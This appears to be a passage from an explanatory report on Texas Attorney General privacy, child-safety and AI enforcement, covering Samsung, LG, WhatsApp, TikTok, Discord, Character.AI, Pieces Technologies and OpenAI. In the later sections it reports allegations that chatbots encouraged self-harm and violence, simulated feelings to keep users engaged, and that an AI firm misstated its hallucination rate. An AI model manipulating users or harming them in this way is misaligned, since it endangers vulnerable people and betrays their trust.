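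On 26 February 2026, Samsung agreed to stop collecting this data unless a Texas customer expressly consents. It must also update its televisions to show clear disclosures and consent screens. The agreement ended the suit less than three months after it began. *Texas AG, Samsung Reach Agreement on Smart TV Data Collection* (Zuberi, 2026) mentions no payment.

LG reached a separate settlement in May that also restricts its use of the technology, according to KSST Radio's *Attorney General Paxton Secures Privacy Agreement With LG* (2026). Neither agreement covers Sony, Hisense or TCL.

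How much these changes help viewers depends on how Samsung designs the consent screens. Many people may refuse if Samsung asks a plain question during setup, but most will probably agree if the question is one of several they accept in order to start watching.

### WhatsApp

The office sued Meta again on 21 May 2026, along with its messaging service WhatsApp, over the privacy of messages. WhatsApp promises end-to-end encryption, which scrambles a message on the sender's device so that only the recipient's device can unscramble it. The Texas Attorney General alleges in *Plaintiff's Original Petition* (2026) that Meta can read virtually all of these messages and has therefore deceived its users. The state's only claim is under the DTPA. It seeks $10,000 per violation and an order barring Meta from accessing the content of Texans' messages without consent.

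The petition relies mainly on a US Commerce Department agent, who reportedly found that Meta stores messages unencrypted and lets some workers view them. The state also points out that WhatsApp keeps its code secret, so outsiders can't check its promise. This is a fair complaint about transparency but not evidence of secret access. The Commerce Department closed its inquiry soon after the agent wrote up the finding, and one person familiar with the matter said senior officials had ordered the closure, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta, WhatsApp Sued by Texas Over Secure Message Protections*. Meta calls the allegations false, as Reuters reported in *Texas sues Meta, WhatsApp over encryption privacy claims* (2026).

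The state will need much stronger evidence to win, such as internal records or testimony from people who read messages. But it has alleged that some of the contractors with access to messages worked in Texas, to try to avoid the jurisdiction problem that hurt its cases against Google and Allstate.

Johnathan Stone, chief of the Consumer Protection Division, is the first signatory of the petition against Meta, followed by three colleagues from the division and several lawyers from Keller Postman. The privacy team sits within the division, but none of the division's four signatories uses a privacy team title. The office had created the specialist team nearly two years earlier but still used a private firm for the case.

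The office also returned to Harrison County, where it had sued Meta in 2022. The DTPA lets the state sue wherever a company has done business, which for a popular app could be almost any county. *Paxton files lawsuits in courts that could have more favorable outcomes* (Despart and Harris, 2026) identified at least 30 suits over nine years with only a tenuous connection to the county where the office filed them.

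### Money, changed practices and the choice of law

| Company | Law | Filed | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (faces) | Biometric law, DTPA | February 2022 | $1.4 billion; procedure for clearing future biometric uses |
| Google | DTPA, biometric law | Two suits in 2022 | $1.375 billion; few new obligations |
| General Motors | DTPA | August 2024 | Still pending in May 2026 |
| Allstate and Arity | TDPSA, data broker law, Insurance Code | January 2025 | Appeal over jurisdiction |
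| Samsung | DTPA | December 2025 | Consent required before collecting viewing data |
| LG | DTPA | December 2025 | Limits on content recognition |
| WhatsApp | DTPA | May 2026 | No ruling reported |

The largest settlements, with Meta and Google, changed company practices the least, because both companies had already dropped or revised most of the practices at issue. Apart from the revenue, the main value of those settlements was to deter other companies, though it is uncertain whether they deter firms of this size. Meta took in $39.1 billion in the quarter before it settled, so its $1.4 billion settlement equaled about three days' revenue, and it has until 2028 to pay. According to *Meta to pay Texas $1 billion in child safety case* (Klibanoff, 2026), the company later agreed to pay the state another $1 billion in a case about children. The February agreement with Samsung probably matters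 more to a Texan with a new Samsung television than either the Meta or the Google privacy settlement.

The TDPSA has unsurprisingly produced no comparable result, since it took effect too late for the conduct in the Meta and Google cases, and companies that cure their violations are not sued. It was in force well before the office sued the television makers, but the DTPA, which dates from 1973, still had advantages. The DTPA gave Samsung no right to cure. The TDPSA also requires consent only for sensitive data, which does not include ordinary records of what someone watches. Under that law, Samsung could generally have collected such records until a customer opted out of their sale or their use for targeted advertising. By suing under the DTPA, the office got Samsung to ask for consent before collecting them.

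## Cases about children and artificial intelligence

Since 2024 the attorney general's office has sued TikTok, Discord and OpenAI over their treatment of minors and settled with a company that sold hospitals AI summaries of patient records. Texas has one law on children online and another on AI, but the office has again relied mainly on the DTPA, the general law against misleading consumers. A federal judge has blocked parts of the children's law, and the AI law is hard to use against a company that meant no harm.

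### The laws on children

Congress passed COPPA, the federal children's privacy law, in 1998. It covers websites and apps aimed at children under 13, and others whose operators know a particular user is under 13. An operator must explain what data it collects and get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting it. Parents can also see the data and have it deleted. The Federal Trade Commission is its main enforcer, but a state attorney general can also sue under it in federal court. COPPA doesn't protect users who are 13 or older, and it usually doesn't require general-audience services to ask users their age.

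Texas's Securing Children Online through Parental Empowerment Act (SCOPE Act) took effect on 1 September 2024 and covers everyone under 18. Most of it applies only to services where people can interact with other users, create a profile and post content that others can see. Such a service must ask new users their age. It needs a verified parent's permission before it sells or shares a minor's personal data, tracks the minor's location or allows purchases, and must give parents tools to control these settings. Parents can ask a court to order a company to comply, but only the Consumer Protection Division can seek penalties, which it does through the DTPA.

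Two trade associations whose members include Google and Meta sued to block the act in July 2024. A student group, a 16-year-old, an advertising agency and a man who posts about bipolar disorder challenged it separately in August. Judge Dana Douglas of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, described what happened next in *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton* (2026).

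| Requirement | District court | Appeals panel, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep known minors away from content that promotes self-harm, eating disorders, drug abuse, bullying or sexual exploitation | Blocked, August 2024 | Still blocked |
| Get a verified parent's consent before showing minors targeted ads | Blocked, February 2025 | Block lifted |
| Try to stop advertisers from offering minors things that are illegal for them | Blocked, February 2025 | Block lifted |
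| Check that visitors are adults if over a third of the content is obscene or harmful to minors | Blocked, February 2025 | Block lifted |
| Ask users their age | Not blocked | Not at issue |

The district judge found that the filtering rule was too vague, restricted too much lawful speech and conflicted with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. That 1996 federal law protects online services from liability as publishers of what other people post. The panel upheld the block under Section 230 alone and did not rule on the free speech arguments. Douglas wrote that a state cannot impose a duty to monitor and remove such posts because that duty treats the service as their publisher.

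The panel lifted the blocks on the two advertising rules because the students and their allies had no right to challenge them. The rules apply only to platforms, and the challengers had not shown that a platform was likely to suppress anything of theirs. Their best evidence was a YouTube executive's statement that the company "may" have to remove too much to comply with the filtering rule. The requirement to check visitors' ages survived because the Supreme Court had upheld a very similar Texas law on pornographic websites in 2025.

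Texas asked the full court to reconsider in August 2026, arguing that the act regulates the platforms' "own expressive choices" rather than other people's speech, according to MLex's *Texas asks US appeals court to revisit challenge to SCOPE Act* (2026). Another federal appeals court accepted a similar argument in 2024, in a case about videos recommended by TikTok's algorithm. On 28 October a majority of the Fifth Circuit's active judges voted to rehear the case. Their order, also titled *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton* (2026), cancels the July ruling and does not set a date for argument. The district court's blocks therefore presumably remain in force. The office can still enforce the rules on asking users' ages, protecting minors' data and giving parents controls.

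### The AI law

TRAIGA, the state's AI law, took effect on 1 January 2026. It forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system:

- with the aim of inciting people to harm themselves or others, or to commit crimes
- with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group, such as people of one race or religion
- with the sole intent of restricting constitutional rights
- with the sole intent of producing child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes

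It also bans systems intended for sexual text conversations in which the chatbot poses as a child, and it bars government agencies from scoring citizens on their social behavior.

Almost all of these rules depend on the company's intent. A chatbot that encourages a suicidal teenager because its developer tested it badly probably does not violate TRAIGA, however serious the harm. Discriminatory results alone are not enough to prove intent.

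Before suing, the office must give a company written notice and 60 days to fix the violation, twice as long as under the general privacy law, the TDPSA. The penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation that the company fails to fix, $80,000 to $200,000 for one that can't be cured, and $2,000 to $40,000 a day for one that continues. A company has a defense if it found the problem through its own testing and otherwise follows a recognized framework for managing AI risk.

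The office does not appear to have sued anyone under TRAIGA yet. It may have sent notices, which it does not have to publish. It left the law out of its October 2026 suit against OpenAI, although the suit described some harms that TRAIGA addresses, such as encouraging suicide. The DTPA's maximum penalty per violation is lower than TRAIGA's top range, but under the DTPA the office does not have to prove that a company intended to cause harm.

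### Pieces Technologies

The office used the DTPA against an AI company before Texas had an AI law. Pieces Technologies, based in Dallas, sold hospitals software that summarizes patients' records for doctors and nurses. At least four large Texas hospitals gave the company patient data in real time. Such software sometimes makes things up, an error known as hallucination, and an invented diagnosis in a summary could lead to the wrong treatment.

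Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. The office concluded that the company's figures were probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals about the product's safety. It did not publish its own error rate, so outsiders can't tell how inaccurate it thought the figures were.

A claim like this is hard to prove. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 1 in 100,000, a tester would have to check about 300,000 outputs and find no severe errors. Even honest testers could get very different rates from the same software, depending on what counts as "severe", whether they count whole summaries or single statements, and who does the checking.

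Under the settlement of 18 September 2024, if Pieces advertises such a figure in the following five years, it must explain what the figure means and how the company calculated it, or have an independent auditor check it. It must also tell customers about the data and models behind its products, their known limits, and how using them could harm patients. Pieces paid no fine. It denied any wrongdoing, said it had stated its error rate accurately, and complained that the office's press release misrepresented the agreement.

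The DTPA could apply to Pieces because the case was about advertising, and the law bars sellers from claiming qualities that their products lack. The lawyers Mollie Bracewell and Ayla Syed explain in *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* (2026) that, in the state's view, it can act against a deceptive statement even if no consumer relied on it or suffered harm. On that view, the office did not need to find a patient whom a bad summary had injured.

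This approach works best against companies that boast about their products, although the DTPA also covers sellers who conceal a known defect to win a sale. The Pieces settlement seems a sensible remedy for hospitals even without a fine, because a buyer who knows how a company measured its error rate can judge whether to trust the figure.

### The TikTok suits

The office sued TikTok under the SCOPE Act on 3 October 2024, about a month after the act took effect. It alleged that TikTok shared and sold minors' personal data without a verified parent's consent and did not give parents adequate controls. TikTok's Family Pairing feature links a parent's account to a teenager's, but the state objected that parents need a TikTok account to use it and that the teenager has to agree. TikTok rejected the allegations and said it offers strong safeguards. Douglas noted that the case does not depend on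 any of the rules that the federal judge blocked.

On 9 January 2025 the office sued TikTok again, this time under the DTPA. It alleged that TikTok presented the app as safe for minors while showing them explicit material and using features that encourage compulsive use. The October suit was about parents' control over data, but this one is about whether TikTok told parents the truth, so a company could comply fully with the SCOPE Act and still lose such a case.

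Neither suit appears to have produced a ruling on whether TikTok broke the law. A ruling in the SCOPE Act case could settle how good a company's parental controls have to be, which matters to every social network with teenage users in Texas.

### Character.AI and DeepSeek

On 12 December 2024 the office opened investigations into Character.AI and 14 other companies, including Reddit, Instagram and Discord, over their treatment of minors. Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters. A few days earlier, two Texas families had sued Character.AI in federal court, alleging that its chatbots had encouraged violence and self-harm and exposed a child to sexual content.

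The Texas Attorney General wrote in a release that the protections of the SCOPE Act and the TDPSA "extend to how minors interact with AI products". The claim is plausible for Character.AI, where users publish characters for others to talk to, but less obvious for a chatbot without social features.

In August 2025 the office sent civil investigative demands (formal orders for documents) to Character.AI and Meta over chatbots presented as sources of mental health support. That inquiry was about deception, since a chatbot presented as a therapist has no license and no duty of confidentiality. Two months later Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18. Texas may have contributed to that decision, but the company also faced lawsuits from families and pressure from other regulators. It is not clear that either inquiry led Texas to sue Character.AI.

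The office's action against the Chinese company DeepSeek concerned national security and privacy more than children. Paxton banned DeepSeek's chatbot from the office's own devices in January 2025, soon after it became popular in the United States. On 14 February he announced an investigation and said the office had notified DeepSeek that the company was violating the TDPSA. The office also demanded that Apple and Google provide their analysis of the app and the documents DeepSeek had submitted to their app stores.

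If that notice met the TDPSA's requirements, the office could have sued about 30 days later, in mid-March 2025. It does not seem to have done so. The office may have found that DeepSeek fixed the violations, or it may have doubted that it could make a company in China pay a judgment. Its demands to Apple and Google avoided that problem, because Texas can enforce its laws against both companies and they control how most people get the app.

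### Discord

In May 2026, the Attorney General sued Discord, a messaging service popular with video game players and one of the targets of the December 2024 inquiry. Crowell & Moring's *Texas Targets Big Tech With Wave of Suits and Investigations* (2026) lists suits against Netflix, WhatsApp and Discord, and an investigation of Meta's smart glasses, all within days of each other.

The state accuses Discord of violating the DTPA by advertising its service as "Safe by Design" and "Safe by Default". Investigators testified in Collin County that many settings that let strangers contact the user were already on when they opened an account for a fictional 13-year-old. The office said a stranger messaged the account within moments and asked for sexual acts within thirty seconds, as Biometric Update reported in *Paxton, NetChoice both declare victory in court decisions on Texas SCOPE Act*.

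That test is directly relevant to the slogan "Safe by Default". The office also cites the 489,782 reports of suspected child sexual exploitation that Discord sent to the national clearinghouse in 2025, more than 1,300 a day. This figure is harder to interpret. It suggests a serious problem, but a company that looked less carefully would have reported fewer cases.

Discord denies the allegations. Its expert witness, Pamela Wisniewski, described safety by design as a way of weighing risks throughout a product's development, not as a fixed standard. She warned that strict settings can push teenagers toward second accounts or less regulated services. The state's strongest response was that Discord already applied stricter defaults in Britain, Australia and Brazil. Wisniewski's concern may be valid, but Discord had evidently accepted that risk in those countries.

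On 24 July 2026 Paxton announced a temporary injunction that the state and Discord had agreed to. Discord had to give Texas users the age checks and default safety settings it uses in Britain within 90 days, and report to the state every 30 days until it finished. It could ask for more time if it was making an honest effort. According to Texas Policy Research's *Texas Secures Discord Injunction as Child Safety Debate Grows* (2026), Discord admitted no liability and kept its right to argue that the case belongs in another court. The suit continues.

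The order may matter more for children in Texas than any eventual penalty. The office used a law with no provisions about children to obtain protections that the SCOPE Act does not clearly require, copying what Britain had already made Discord build. The order also burdens adults, because a service can't check children's ages without checking everyone else's.

### OpenAI and Sam Altman

On 23 October 2026 the office sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in Collin County. It brought claims under the DTPA and the SCOPE Act, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT Safety and Minors' Access* (2026), which quotes from the petition.

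In its DTPA claim, the state alleges that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as safe and reliable while failing to warn of its dangers. It alleges that the chatbot encourages self-harm and simulates human feelings so that people will trust it and keep using it. The state cites the death of a Texas teenager and says he had heard from ChatGPT that he could safely combine Xanax with kratom, a plant-based drug. It also cites mass shootings in Florida and British Columbia whose perpetrators had used ChatGPT beforehand. All three incidents were already the subject of other lawsuits.

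Proving that ChatGPT caused any of these deaths would be difficult, but the DTPA claim does not require it. The state has to show that OpenAI's public statements were misleading. Evidence of the deaths would support the state's case if OpenAI knew of similar dangers and advertised the product as safe anyway.

The state alleges under the SCOPE Act that the free version of ChatGPT has no age check and that the paid version does not verify the age a user gives. It also alleges that OpenAI does not confirm who a minor's parents are or give them the controls the act requires. OpenAI does offer parental controls, so part of the dispute will be about whether they meet the act's requirements.

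But the act may not cover ChatGPT. Most of its rules apply to services where users interact with one another, and ChatGPT is mainly a conversation between one person and a machine. The act also exempts services that mainly provide content "primarily generated or selected by" the company and have only incidental social features. The state could point to features such as group chats, but OpenAI has a strong argument that the act doesn't apply. If OpenAI argues that it generates ChatGPT's answers itself, though, it can hardly claim protection under Section 230, which covers content that someone else provides.

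The state wants penalties under the DTPA and an order that would keep minors in Texas off ChatGPT. It also wants to stop OpenAI from releasing any new model to Texans until a court-approved independent evaluator has reviewed its safeguards. TRAIGA contains no such requirement. The office will probably struggle to get the review requirement, because a judge would have to impose on one company an advance approval process that the legislature did not adopt for the industry.

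OpenAI replied that it had worked with experts to reduce risks and add safeguards. It said it wanted to work with Texas on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". No court has ruled on the claims.

There is little sign that the privacy team led the case. Klibanoff reported in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (2026) that the state's outside lawyers include Ashley Keller, whose firm also represented Texas against Meta, and Tony Buzbee, who defended Paxton at his 2023 impeachment trial. Members of the privacy team may have helped, since their division enforces both laws, but the published accounts do not mention the team.

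### The question of motive

The office filed the suit eleven days before the election in which Paxton was running for the US Senate. His largest donor was Elon Musk, who had spent nearly $200 million to support him. Musk helped found OpenAI, left in 2018 after a bitter conflict with Altman, later sued the company unsuccessfully, and owns a competing chatbot, Grok. These facts appear in a longer version of the Texas Tribune's article, The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (2026). The article raises the possibility of a political motive but doesn't assert one, and includes no reply from the office on that point. In its press release, the office blamed the harms it listed on OpenAI's "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race".

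Musk's money is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because other states sued too. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI and Altman dates from 1 June 2026, nearly five months before the Texas suit. Eight more states sued on 14 October, including Arizona, whose attorney general is a Democrat. Paxton had also spent two years suing social media companies on similar claims about children, so a case against the most popular chatbot was a natural next step.

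The office's treatment of Grok is harder to defend. Grok drew criticism for letting users turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexual deepfakes. California's attorney general opened an investigation in January 2026, but Texas had taken no action against Musk by the time it sued OpenAI, according to the Tribune. TRAIGA might not have helped, because it bans only systems whose sole purpose is to make such images. But the office could have opened an inquiry under the DTPA, as it did with Character.AI over its chatbots' claims about mental health. The suit against OpenAI can be justified without assuming a political motive, but the office has offered no comparable explanation for not acting against Musk's company.
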